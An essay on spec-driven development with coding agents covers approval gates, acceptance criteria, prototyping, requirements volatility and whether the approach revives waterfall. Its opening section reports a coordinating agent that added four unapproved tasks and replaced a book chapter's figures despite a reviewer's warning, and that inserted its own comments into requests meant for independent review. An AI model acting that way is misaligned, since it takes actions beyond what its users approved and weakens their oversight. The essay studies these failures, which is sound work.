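In Abdo and Brom's own workflow for Claude Code, the user must approve the decision record, specification, plan and task list, each before the next stage begins. The two researchers were the only users, and they went through these approvals for nine pieces of work. The study shows some ways an approval can fail, but it doesn't count the mistakes they caught, so it can't show how well the approvals worked.

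In one project, the coordinating agent asked whether to keep the original figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. The researchers replied that it should redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this vague answer as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to a list that the researchers had already approved. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. The coordinating agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes, without asking for approval. The researchers objected after it had replaced the figures and ordered it to undo the change.

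The opposite also happened in the same project, when an agent noticed a problem and no person responded. During four different tasks, it noted that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures. The coordinator copied each note into a log, but nobody acted until the researchers came across the problem while reading the chapter.

How much a person has to approve at once may also matter. In one project, the agent proposed eight notes for the project's permanent memory and presented them one by one, and the researchers rejected five. In another project, they approved all the proposed notes at once. The second set may have been better, but a tool could easily present decisions one at a time, so it would be worth testing whether that helps people catch mistakes.

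### When the specification, code and tests are all wrong

A user who doesn't read the plan might expect the tests to catch a mistake. Agents also write most of the tests, however, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that one misunderstanding can pass from the specification to both the code and the tests. In the shop, the agent might write:

| | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Specification | An account is unused if it has had no order for 12 months. |
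| Code | Delete accounts whose last order is more than 12 months old. |
| Test | Create an account whose last order was 13 months ago, and check that the program deletes it. |

When the specification, the code and the test all contain the same mistake, the test passes and the code matches the specification. An agent that compares the three will find nothing wrong. It would need an outside source to reveal the mistake, such as the owner, the original request or a customer complaint.

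Separate agents for the three jobs wouldn't necessarily help. If the agent that writes the tests works from the specification, it will test for orders too. An agent that also gets the owner's original words might notice that "used" could mean something else, but it would still have to ask what the owner meant.

### What could people check instead?

If people won't read everything, they could concentrate on the parts that matter most. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a person should write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else. The owner of the shop might write:

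```
- Never delete an account if someone has logged in to it
  in the last 12 months.
- If the customer logs in after the warning, keep the account.
```

The interviews offer weak support for the idea that people catch mistakes when they review a plan or specification. Eleven participants set or checked the acceptance criteria, or defined or reviewed the tests. Only two of them described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The researchers say they can't show that these habits prevented any defects. People who define their own criteria may just feel more confident.

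Writing the criteria is probably safer than approving the agent's version. An owner who has logins in mind will mention them when writing the criteria, but when reviewing the agent's version has to notice that it refers to orders instead. Most participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* missed this kind of mistake. Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing criteria that people wrote, criteria they only reviewed, and criteria nobody reviewed, by counting the defects each kind fails to catch.

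The owner's two criteria still don't cover customers with unspent gift cards, so an agent could meet both and delete those customers' balances.

The owner could also have a second agent check the draft for faults. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, a reviewing agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects. For 15 of 20 documents, including every specification, its first review reported at least one fault serious enough to block the work. The most common were technical claims without evidence, subjective acceptance criteria and checks that nobody could run as written. Nobody verified that these were real defects. Only five of the agent's 111 reports listed no faults, although its instructions described a clean report as the usual answer, so it may have reported too many.

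It isn't clear how much it helps to have a separate agent do the review. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which a reviewer in a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the session that had written the text, but didn't do significantly better than a single review in that session. In their own workflow, the reviewer was supposed to judge each document independently, but in 39 of 81 cases the coordinating agent added its own comments to the request, such as claims that it had fixed earlier problems.

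Telling reviewers which specific defects to look for may matter more. They also cite a 1995 experiment in which people inspecting requirements found more faults when they looked for specific kinds of defect than when they used a general checklist or no method. The agent reviewing the shop's plan could be told to question every definition. It might then ask what counts as using an account, and the owner could answer in one word. If the agent answers the question itself, the owner doesn't get to decide.

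Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that tools show revisions to the acceptance criteria as differences, with the old wording next to the new:

```
- Never delete an account with a login in the last 12 months.
+ Never delete an account with an order in the last 12 months.
```

Here the owner only has to check one changed word instead of a whole document. This would help when an agent edits a document the owner has already approved, as in the earlier example where it removed "Old passwords keep working" from its plan. It doesn't help with the first draft, where everything is new. It also doesn't show what else the change affects. For example, the warning email, in a different file, may still tell customers that they can keep their account by logging in.

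## What if users learn what they want only by seeing the software?

The owner of the online shop knew what counted as using an account, so one good question could have corrected the plan. Questions help less when the user doesn't have an answer yet. Someone who asks for a 30-minute idle limit may discover it is too short only after the website signs them out three times in one afternoon.

### Three reasons for the same request

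Suppose that a week after the idle limit goes live, the website's owner tells the agent, "Don't sign people out while they're typing." The agent can't tell from this sentence why the owner didn't ask earlier. There are at least three possible reasons, and a better document would have helped with some more than others.

| What the owner wanted before the feature existed | What a better document could have done |
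|---|---|
| Typing should count as activity, but the owner forgot to mention it. | Included the rule from the start, if a template or a question had reminded the owner. |
| The owner had never thought about typing. | Prompted the owner to decide, or listed typing as an open question. |
| Typing should not count, because someone might leave a half-finished form open on a shared computer. The owner changed their mind after losing a long message. | Nothing at first. Afterwards, it could record the new rule and the reason for it. |

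An owner who forgot to write down a requirement still knows it and only has to tell the agent. Most experiments on clarifying questions test this situation, because their simulated users have the full specification from the start.

A heading such as "Edge cases" can prompt the owner to decide something they had left open. But they may write a guess under the heading and change their mind once they see the software. Until then, the specification looks complete, so the agent has no reason to ask.

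An owner can change their mind after seeing the software even though the specification was correct when they approved it and the agent implemented it correctly. In that case, a more detailed specification would only have described the unwanted behavior more exactly.

### The classical arguments

Software engineers debated this long before coding agents existed. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, opposed the advice to complete a specification before building. They gave two reasons why specifying and building have to overlap.

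A specification may be impossible to meet with the available technology. "On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation" (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives the example of a controller for a machine that sorts packages into bins. The packages slide down pipes that branch at two-way switches, and the controller sets each switch before the package arrives. The obvious specification is that every package must reach its own bin. But packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and a switch can't safely turn while a package is passing through it. If two packages bunch together, the second may follow the first into the wrong pipe. The specification therefore has to allow for some misrouted packages and state what the controller should do about them.

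Their other reason is that programmers can think of something better while building the software. A programmer who needs a search command for a text editor might reuse an existing search routine that also accepts wildcards, symbols that stand for any text. Supporting wildcards then becomes part of what the editor is supposed to do, although nobody had asked for it.

The router example is convincing for a machine nobody has built before. An engineer who has built one could include the rule for misrouted packages from the start, so the newer the problem, the more the two activities must overlap.

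In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) considered it impossible for clients, even working with a software engineer, to specify a modern software product completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it. He wrote that clients usually don't know which questions they have to answer and have rarely thought about the problem in enough detail. Because software does things over time, people also find it hard to imagine how it will behave.

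Some of these reasons are stronger than others. An agent can supply many of the missing questions, and a patient client can work through the details, but neither helps much if the client can't imagine what it's like to use the program. Brooks also wrote from experience and gave no measurements. "Impossible" seems too strong for a small program that converts one file format into another, though it's plausible for a product with many screens.

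He also observed that when people find software useful, they try it on cases at or beyond the edge of its original purpose. The website's later training videos, for example, were a problem that trying the first version wouldn't have revealed.

The software engineer Barry Boehm popularized the phrase "I'll know it when I see it" for users who can't describe what they want. He described an approach that suits them, in which they get a small working product early and their experience with it determines what to build next. There is some evidence that users' standards can change as they look at the software, although the phrase suggests that they already have a standard and just need something to apply it to.

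### People revise their criteria as they judge results

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners judge the output of a language model, GPT-3.5. It had picked out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of automatic checks for good output, using a tool that suggested criteria and asked them to grade examples thumbs up or down.

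Five of the nine changed their criteria while grading. They added new criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and reinterpreted existing ones. Two people, for example, first required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing more results, they wanted to require only that most of them were. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

They describe a circular problem in which people needed criteria to grade the output but had to grade output to find their criteria. One participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and wondered whether names taken from hashtags should be allowed at all. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

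The added criteria look like choices that people hadn't made beforehand. The relaxed ones are harder to interpret. Someone who accepts "most" instead of "all" may have realized that the strict rule didn't matter, or may have given up on getting better results from GPT-3.5. In the second case, they still want the strict rule met, and a better model might meet it.

The study was also small, and its participants mostly worked on a task the researchers had given them, so they may have had weaker opinions than they would about their own product. They were judging text, whereas someone trying a website can run into problems that appear only after several clicks.

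Still, the study is a reason to treat acceptance criteria as provisional until the user has seen a first version. Users can still follow the advice to write the criteria themselves, as long as they can easily change them afterwards. The tool in the study made this difficult, because participants who thought of a new criterion while grading had to wait for the tool to finish its checks and then start again. One participant twice gave output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, although they no longer thought it was bad. A user might defend an old acceptance criterion for the same reason.

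### How often do users change their minds?

Software engineers use the term requirements volatility for how much the requirements change during a project. A simple way to measure it is to count the requirements added, changed or removed and divide by the number at the start. If a specification starts the month with 20 requirements and the team adds three, changes two and removes one, the volatility for that month is 30%.

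This number is easy to misread. It doesn't distinguish between a forgotten rule, a late decision and a change of mind, and it includes changes unrelated to the user, such as a new law. It also depends on wording. Raising the idle limit from 30 minutes to 60 changes the requirement "Sessions expire after 30 minutes" but not "Login must be secure", so a vaguer document seems more stable.

The count also misses changes that nobody writes down. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, people said that what they wanted kept developing as they built, but most specification files in the repositories studied had a single recorded commit, which would suggest almost no volatility.

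There don't seem to be good volatility figures for software built with coding agents. The closest thing is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had chosen to publish their conversations with agents. A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal but make detailed corrections, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" change the goal partway through. In one "mind changer" session, the user first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it.

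Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 8.0% of the other sessions. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, accounting for 36.7% of vibe-coding sessions.

These percentages are very rough. In a test on 100 sessions, the model chose the same label as the human reviewers only 69% of the time, and errors at that rate could easily double or halve such a small category. The model's instructions could also lead it to count too few or too many mind changers. It was told to choose the dominant behavior and not to rely on one incident, so it may miss a user who changed their mind once. It was also told to use the "mind changer" label for most sessions with several goals and a change of goal, which could include people who had moved on to another job.

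Studies of single sessions also tend to miss this kind of learning. An owner who tries the idle limit for two weeks and then raises it will normally do so in a new session, where the change looks like an ordinary request. The true share of changed wishes could therefore be much higher than 8%.

Baumann and colleagues also found that in about 46% of user messages, the user objected to what the agent had just done by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The "correction" label covers both "I said X, not Y" and "actually, let's do X instead", so the figure doesn't show how often users changed their minds. The share of objections was 74% for work on user interfaces, one of the two highest for any topic. This fits the idea that people need to see a screen before they can judge it, but agents may also make more mistakes with layouts.

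Some users change direction after seeing only a plan, without needing working software. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and ask to start work, a step that made up only 0.1% of all its actions. The data don't distinguish users who were correcting a misunderstanding from those who had changed their minds.

### Benchmarks that reveal the requirements in stages

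Two benchmarks described earlier draw on SWE-chat. *SWE-Together* takes some of its tasks from the collection, and SWE-INTERACT bases its simulated user on behavior recorded there.

SWE-INTERACT showed how badly agents handle requirements that arrive late. Its simulated user had the complete specification from the start, so the paper didn't show how people work out their requirements.

A benchmark could include a change of mind by having the simulated user accept 30 minutes at first and ask for 60 later. Researchers would have to write both requests in advance, as Onagh and Nayebi did in the 72-person experiment. Such a test can measure how well an agent revises its work, but only people who use the software can show what they learn from it.

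One experiment, in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), let people respond to what an agent had made, although the agent was building tests for other AI agents rather than ordinary software. It improved the tests over ten rounds. They were supposed to be valid but difficult, so a low score was a good result. When a person described the desired test in one sentence, the model that had built it scored 84.4 out of 100 on it. With a detailed description and a set of chosen sources, the score fell to 43.5, so a fuller document helped a lot.

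For a different test, the researchers gave the agent a detailed description, let it work for five rounds, and then split the run in two. In one branch, a person looked at the results and told the agent what to do next, while in the other the agent continued alone. The branch with the person produced the harder test, though both started from the same description. This was a single comparison, and the person may have contributed expertise the agent lacked rather than learned anything new about what they wanted. But the person could give this advice only after seeing what the agent had built.

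### Building a disposable version first

If users have to try software before they can specify it, they can have the agent build a rough version, learn from it and then write the specification. Brooks recommended prototypes for this purpose. He described a prototype as performing the main tasks but not handling exceptions or invalid input, because the client only needs it to find out whether the idea works.

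When they have only a vague idea of what they want, some of the practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues work it out by seeing what a coding agent builds. One said that "the more you create, the better you'll become at knowing what you want". Participants also skipped the specification when they needed only a prototype.

For the idle limit, the owner might type:

```
On a separate branch, build a rough version of the idle sign-out.
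Set the limit to 2 minutes so that I can try it.
Don't write tests or handle unusual cases.
```

The owner starts a long message, stops to think, and loses it when the login page appears. Then they play a video, and the same thing happens. After that, they can ask the agent to write a specification from what they noticed:

```
- Typing counts as activity.
- The page shows a warning one minute before it signs anyone out.
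- The website keeps unsent text and restores it after login.
- OPEN: Does a playing video count as activity?
```

The owner probably wouldn't have thought of the third requirement without the lost message. But they can't tell from the prototype whether 30 minutes is the right limit, because they shortened the limit to two minutes for testing. They would have to use the real version for a few weeks to find out.

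The owner can then delete the branch and have the agent implement the specification in a new session. If the rough code is left in place, the agent may find it and copy its shortcuts, such as the missing error handling. A new session also keeps the agent from building on its own early guesses, as models tended to do when Laban and colleagues revealed instructions piece by piece. Throwing the prototype away takes some discipline because it may already look finished.

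What the owner rejected is also worth recording. Agarwal and colleagues cite Parnas and Clements, who argued that documentation should describe a system as if its designers had worked everything out rationally, but should also record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The specification could include the line "We tried signing people out without a warning, and it lost unsent messages." Without that line, a later agent might remove the warning to simplify the page.

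Berry and Wing (1984) suggest that prototyping first and specifying first can both produce good software because, either way, the final implementation is the second time someone has thought carefully about the problem. If they are right, a prototype helps only a user who really tries it. An owner who has the agent build a rough version, glances at it and approves a specification written by the same agent has hardly thought about the problem.

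Coding agents have made prototypes much faster to build. In 1986 Brooks didn't expect artificial intelligence to transform software development, because he thought the hard part was deciding what to build, and better tools for expressing the decision wouldn't help much. But an agent that can build three versions of a page in an afternoon also helps with the decision, since the owner can try all three. The owner's time then becomes the main limit, because the owner still has to use each version long enough to notice what is wrong with it.

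Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of the two orders with coding agents. Such experiments are difficult for any method, because many teams have to build the same thing before the differences between them average out. According to Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), most writers of the time agreed that the right mixture of specifications and prototypes depends on the situation, but few offered a systematic way to choose it.

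### What people can know before they build

Some requirements don't depend on what the user likes. A shop has to send payment requests in the format its payment provider accepts. An employer may have to keep certain records for a fixed number of years, and a medical pump must never exceed a safe dose. Trying a prototype is a poor way to discover such rules, because a program can look and feel right while breaking them.

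Brooks also argues that much of software's complexity comes from its interfaces with people and other systems. A program has to fit institutions and systems that other people designed, so redesigning the program can't remove this complexity. The requirements these outside institutions and systems impose belong in the specification from the start. They can still change, for example if a provider introduces a new format, but not because of the owner's experience with the first version.

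A regulation can still leave a choice open, such as how many minutes count as "a reasonable period".

Some participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues preferred to write a specification first when the stakes were high and they already knew what they wanted. But stakes can also be high when people don't yet know what they want. A hospital may be unsure how a screen for prescribing drugs should work, which is a reason to let doctors try a prototype with invented patients before anyone specifies the real screen.

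A practical rule comes from the spiral model, Boehm's method of developing software in cycles and deciding at each one what is most likely to go wrong. As *Spiral development* explains, a team should specify something precisely if that lowers the risk, as with the interface between hardware and software, and leave it open if precision would raise the risk, as with the layout of a screen. The idle limit has both kinds of requirement:

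With these fixes, the server ends the session even if the page is not responding, and signing out also ends the session in the company login system.

Decide after trying it
- What the warning looks like and when it appears
- Whether a playing video counts as activity
```

The 30-minute limit could go under either heading. It is fixed if the owner's insurer requires it, but if the owner just picked a round number, they should try it first.

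## Is spec-driven development a return to waterfall?

Software teams have long had to decide which requirements to settle before building. In waterfall development, a team writes down all the requirements first, then designs the whole system, codes it, and tests it only at the end. Critics say that spec-driven development brings waterfall back, which is a serious charge because most programmers now regard waterfall as a mistake.

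### What Royce drew, and what he warned about

Writers usually trace waterfall to a 1970 paper by Royce, *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*. Royce, who had worked on software for planning spacecraft missions, drew a staircase of seven steps: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. He didn't call it a waterfall, as *The Waterfall Model* points out, and many people who cite the paper haven't read it.

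Royce wrote that working this way "is risky and invites failure". Testing comes near the end, and the team can't measure the program's speed or storage needs until then. If the results are bad, a small repair won't be enough. The team has to change the design, which may break the requirements behind it, and the project has to start over. Royce warned that the schedule or budget could overrun by up to 100%.

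Leanpub's *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?* reads this warning as applying only to a process that never returns to earlier steps. In this reading, Royce considered the approach "fundamentally sound" once corrections could pass between neighboring steps. That seems too generous, because in Royce's own example a failure in testing leads back to the design and the requirements, well beyond the neighboring step.

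His remedies partly support both sides of today's argument. He wanted far more documentation than most programmers would choose to write. For $5 million of hardware he expected a 30-page specification, and for $5 million of software more than a thousand pages. He thought a spoken record was too intangible to base decisions on, a reason that would also apply to coding agents. But he also advised teams to build any new kind of program twice, perhaps spending 10 months of a 30-month project on a pilot version. He wanted the customer formally involved at several points before delivery.

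Royce thought analysis and coding were enough, without the other waterfall steps, for a small program that its builders would use themselves. Practitioners who skip the specification for one-off scripts follow much the same rule.

### The charge

*Spec-Driven Development* (Zaninotto, 2025) is the fullest case against the tools. Zaninotto, who runs the software company Marmelab, argues that planning can't remove the uncertainty in software development, and that a large design written in advance only accumulates untested assumptions.

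Coding agents make this worse because they produce text easily. In one of his examples, a developer wanted a time-tracking app to display the current date, and Spec Kit produced eight files with 1,300 lines of text. Somebody has to check all of it for mistakes. The technical documents already contain code, so developers review code twice, first in the plan and then in the finished program. Even after this extra work, the agent may still not follow the plan. In another example, the agent marked the task "verify implementation" as done although it had written only instructions for manual testing and no unit tests.

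Zaninotto also asks who should do the reviewing. A reviewer needs knowledge of the business to catch errors in the requirements and programming skill to catch errors in the design, and few people have both.

Böckeler reported similar trouble from her trial of Kiro and Spec Kit in autumn 2025. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it turned the bug into four "user stories" (short descriptions of what someone wants from the software and why) with 16 acceptance criteria. One story covered handling edge cases gracefully if new data formats appeared later.

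Böckeler used Spec Kit on a medium-sized feature, a window summarizing data from an existing dashboard. Its files repeated each other and the existing code, and she wrote that she would rather review code. When the agent researched the project, it correctly described some existing classes, but it then wrongly treated these descriptions as new requirements and wrote the classes again. She never finished the feature, and thought she could have built it with ordinary prompting in the time she spent running the tool and reviewing its output.

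These are two people's experiences with early versions of the tools, and some of the complaints may already be out of date. For example, GitHub has since added a shorter workflow for bugs. The complaint about untested assumptions doesn't depend on the version, because it would apply even to a short, well-written specification.

Andrea Laforgia renewed that complaint in November 2026, in an essay calling spec-driven development "waterfall in a hoodie". *Spec-Driven Development is not Waterfall in a Hoodie* (Martinelli, 2026) summarizes the argument that a team discovers wrong assumptions too late if it has to approve a written spec before anyone builds and tests the code. In Laforgia's example, refund software passes all its tests, but nobody had asked about partial refunds.

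### Model-driven development tried something similar

Böckeler compares the most ambitious form of spec-driven development, in which people edit only the spec, with an earlier method she used at the start of her career. In model-driven development, a team described a program in a formal model, either a diagram or a small special-purpose language, and a code generator turned the model into code. An invented example of such a language:

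```
Screen "Request refund" {
  show   Order.number, Order.total
  input  Refund.reason
  button "Send" -> Screen "Refund received"
}
```

The method never took hold for business applications. In Böckeler's view, the models were at an awkward level of abstraction and brought too much overhead and too many constraints. Her teams also had to build the generators themselves. For example, if the shop wants customers to attach a photo to this request and the language has no word for a photo, somebody has to extend both the language and the generator before anyone can add one line to the screen.

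A language model removes that obstacle, because the owner can write "let customers attach a photo" in plain English. But formal models had advantages that plain text lacks. A program could check that `Order.total` existed and that every button led somewhere, and a generator produced the same code from the same model every time. Böckeler worries that specs maintained as the main source could be as inflexible as the old models and as unpredictable as language models.

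The comparison is a warning about that form of spec-driven development. It isn't an argument against writing a page of requirements, having an agent implement them and then editing the code as usual. Böckeler herself often writes a careful spec before giving an agent a task.

### The defence

The tools' makers and many users answer that waterfall failed because each cycle took so long, and that agents have shortened the cycle. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who has written about spec-driven development on Kiro's blog, accepts that people rarely know all of a project's requirements in advance. In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Brooker (2026) therefore argues that people should keep revising the specification and have agents update the code to match, rather than write the whole specification first. The cycle is the same as in other iterative methods, except that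 people work on the specification instead of the code.

GitHub similarly promises that Spec Kit users can change course by updating the spec, regenerating the plan and leaving the rest to the agent. Atomic Object's *Spec-Driven Development Is Not Waterfall* describes rewriting a spec at 2 PM and shipping the result by 4 PM as normal practice. Freezing a document was reasonable when programmers took months to implement it, because a late change could wreck the project. Atomic Object thinks this reason disappears when an agent does most of the implementation.

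Some supporters accept the comparison. Atlassian, which sells its own coding agent, likens spec-driven development to waterfall as a compliment, because both aim to stop errors before they spread. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes combining formal specification up front with fast implementation by agents, with explicit gates where a person signs off.

Martinelli gives the most specific reply to Laforgia. He agrees that feedback from working software matters most and that people skim large documents instead of reviewing them, but he blames batch size. In the process he recommends, a domain expert writes one use case, which describes one thing a user wants to do, with its variations and business rules. The agent builds it and writes the tests, and users try the result. What they learn goes back into the use case. A round takes a few hours to a few days. Martinelli offers training in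 spec-driven development, so he has an interest in the answer, but his description is precise enough to compare with what the tools do.

### How much does a team approve at once?

Today's specifications are tiny by the standards of 1970. Agarwal and colleagues measured 14,599 specifications in 257 repositories, excluding OpenSpec's change records. The typical repository had 19 specs of 673 words each.

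The length of the document is only a rough guide, though. The number of untested decisions a team approves together matters more. If a feature depends on ten decisions and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. A team that builds and tries them one at a time will initially make just as many mistakes, but it can find each one before other decisions depend on it.

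Martinelli concedes that Laforgia is right about tools that put approval gates around a whole feature or a whole system. This is a large concession because Spec Kit and Kiro both work feature by feature by default. A feature may be as small as one use case, so a careful team can still keep the batches small. But the tools don't require small batches, and an agent that turns a small bug into 16 acceptance criteria makes them larger. The interviewees who designed a whole system before any code existed, sometimes over months, were much closer to waterfall.

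### How soon does anyone try the software?

The strongest argument that spec-driven development is not a return to waterfall is its speed. Agents took hours to build even the large games in the study by Bai and colleagues, whereas Royce's pilot version alone might take 10 months. A team using agents can therefore find out the same day that it specified the wrong thing.

Trying the software gives a team more useful feedback than reading a requirements document, a design and a task list. Reading them does produce early feedback, but people often approve plausible plans with mistakes in them. The documents can also delay trying the software. When Böckeler tested Spec Kit, she spent her time reviewing files and never had a finished feature to try.

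The defenders also disagree about review gates. Atomic Object says that if a stakeholder has to approve the requirements before anyone writes code, the team is working under waterfall constraints, whatever it calls the process. GitHub tells users not to start a phase until they have fully validated the previous one. In *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, Brandt counts review gates among the four features that distinguish spec-driven development from ordinary planning documents. A gate adds little delay when a developer approves their own half-page spec in five minutes, but it adds more when the team has to wait for a committee to meet, and an agent that writes code faster can't shorten that wait.

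Brooker's own argument contains a similar tension. He sees the largest gains in teams whose agents can work alone for long periods, guided by a specification, but the longer an agent works alone, the more it builds before a person can object. This is fine if the specification is right or the agent can test its work against the requirement. It is riskier when only the user can judge a choice.

### What does it cost to change course?

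An agent can rewrite code in minutes, so a late change no longer has to double the budget. This weakens Royce's main objection for a lot of ordinary software. A late change still costs something, because staff who have learned the old screens need retraining.

Specifications can also make a change more work. A new rule may affect the requirements, design, task list, code and tests, while a team without a spec would only have to change the code and tests. An agent can edit all five, but somebody should then check them. One of Laforgia's tests for a good process is whether it avoids the need to keep two descriptions consistent. Martinelli answers that his process checks that every step and rule has matching code and tests, which exposes mismatches. That is useful, but the team still has to maintain both descriptions.

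Regenerated code needs checking too, including the parts that were not supposed to change. Böckeler's results with Tessl varied from run to run, so even a small edit to a spec may change the program a lot.

Some evidence suggests that people revise specs and code together. Agarwal and colleagues collected 5,979 pull requests that touched a spec, and 81.2% of them also changed code. Atomic Object recommends changing both together as a sign that a spec is a working tool. But the collection excludes pull requests that changed only code, so it can't be used to measure how often people let a spec fall out of date. Some pull requests that changed both may also have added a new spec with its first implementation, rather than revising either.

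The same toolkit can support waterfall or something much more flexible. A team can avoid most of waterfall's problems by specifying one small piece, trying it and editing the spec, but if it approves a long specification and first tries the software after the agent has built all of it, it has most of those problems, though it runs into them in a day instead of a year. Nobody seems to have counted how many teams work each way.

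### When an hour of specification pays for itself

SE Radio (2026) summarizes an interview in which Brooker explains that faster code generation moves the bottleneck to requirements, design, testing and validation. An example with invented numbers shows why the speed of building and the speed of checking lead to different advice.

The owner of an online shop wants a new feature. Without a specification, there is a 50% chance that the first version is wrong, and somebody has to build and check it again. An hour spent on a specification, including the time to read it, lowers that chance to 20%. The second version is always right. The average total is then:

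```
Without a specification:  1.5 × (building + checking)
With a specification:     1 hour + 1.2 × (building + checking)
```

The specification takes an hour and saves 30% of the combined building and checking time, so it saves time overall when building and checking together take more than about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

| | Building | Checking | Average total without a spec | Average total with a spec |
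|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer writes the feature by hand | 20 hours | 4 hours | 36 hours | 29.8 hours |
| An agent builds a new page layout | 0.1 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.7 hours |
| An agent builds a refund calculation | 0.1 hours | 6 hours | 9.2 hours | 8.3 hours |

The hour was clearly worth it when a programmer did the work by hand, but it no longer is for the page layout, because the owner can look at the page, say what is wrong and have a new version six minutes later. Zaninotto has this situation in mind. He built a 3D sculpting tool with Claude Code in about 10 hours without a spec, adding small features and correcting them as he went. He could judge each result just by using the tool.

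The refund calculation is just as quick to build, but somebody has to test full refunds, partial refunds, discounts and foreign currencies, and compare the results with the accounts. Each wrong version takes another six hours to check, so writing the specification still saves time, though only about 50 minutes. If its acceptance criteria also shorten each round of checking from six hours to four, the average total falls to 5.9 hours. InfoQ likewise describes a shift in the bottleneck from generating code to verifying it.

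The result depends heavily on how many mistakes the specification prevents. If the owner can't tell what they want until they have used the feature, an hour of writing might only lower the chance of a wrong first version from 50% to 45%. For the refund calculation, that would save about 18 minutes, so the owner should build something first. The benefit would also shrink if a better model guessed right more often without a spec.

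A specification can also take less than an hour to write. If ten minutes of writing prevented just as many mistakes, it would save time overall whenever building and checking took more than 33 minutes. Even the page layout would just about meet that threshold. This supports Martinelli's advice to specify one small thing at a time, and it counts against any workflow that produces 1,300 lines about a date.

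The example leaves out mistakes that nobody notices before release. Suppose the check misses one wrong version in ten, and each missed mistake takes 40 hours to fix. The specification prevents some of these mistakes, which saves roughly another 1.2 hours on average, enough to justify an hour of writing even when building and checking are quick. Teams that decide whether to write a spec only by the size of the change may overlook these mistakes, which teams that decide by risk take into account.

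### What large organizations report

Several large organizations have described their own experience with spec-driven development. Their reports have no comparison groups, and some of the organizations sell related tools or services.

Microsoft described in September 2026 how its internal IT organization had adopted Spec Kit, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Individual developers had already become faster with AI, but their teams had not. The organization now has product managers, developers and architects work on a shared specification, and it advises them to resolve ambiguity before implementation begins. That advice sounds like waterfall, but its engineers also found that smaller specs were easier to review and let teams build in steps, and one product manager valued showing customers a prototype sooner. The account includes no figures for speed or quality.

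Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a team that repeatedly added new types of asset to a system, with similar changes each time. The team wrote the common pattern into reusable specs and recorded only the differences for each new type, which cut the work from two or three weeks to a few days. Much of this gain may come from recognizing the pattern and turning it into configuration, which a team could also do without specs. The team also knew the requirements unusually well because it had built nearly the same thing several times before.

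Kartik (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports in *From specification to production* that agents turned natural-language requirements into an enterprise platform in four weeks. That is fast for such a platform, but without a similar project for comparison, we can't tell how much the specification contributed to the speed.

In *Agentic-Agile* (2026), a Microsoft strategist describes writing the specifications for an AI assistant called Minthe before any code. Agents then updated the design documents, which drifted from the original specs, and the conflicting text confused other agents working in parallel. The project switched to small GitHub issues, each with its own acceptance criteria. Agents treat an issue as fixed while they work on it, and people review the results before the next group of issues begins. Freezing a document this small does little harm, because a correction can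 go into the next issue. The project had also put off automated testing, and by the time it added the tests, some features rested on unchecked assumptions and had to be redone.

Brandt, an engineer at the American insurer GEICO, rejects the waterfall label because specifications change along with the system, but he warns against spending two days on a perfect specification for a feature that the company cancels a few weeks later. He cites a 2025 report in which developers using AI completed 21% more tasks while pull request review time rose by 91%. Adding specifications gives the same reviewers more to read. Brandt considers it plausible that mistakes take less effort to catch in a specification than in code, but says nobody has proved it at scale. He advises teams to measure whether their total review time falls or the work just moves to an earlier stage.

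## Is there knowledge about a program that no document can hold?

Both sides of the waterfall argument assume that a team can write down what the next programmer or agent needs to know, but they disagree about when to do it. The computer scientist Peter Naur thought the most important part couldn't be written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding in their own heads, which he called a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. If he was right, an agent that starts each session with only files lacks that understanding, however good the files are.

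### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who tells good jokes has a theory of joking only if they can also explain how jokes work and defend the explanation.

Ryle denied that skill consists of following rules, because people can follow a rule well or badly. If following it well required a further rule, that rule would need another, and so on without end. Naur added that having Newton's theory, for example, takes more than knowing that force equals mass times acceleration. A person must also recognize that a swinging pendulum and an orbiting planet are both cases of it. Naur thought nobody could reduce such similarities to criteria, any more than they could the similarity between two faces or two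 tunes.

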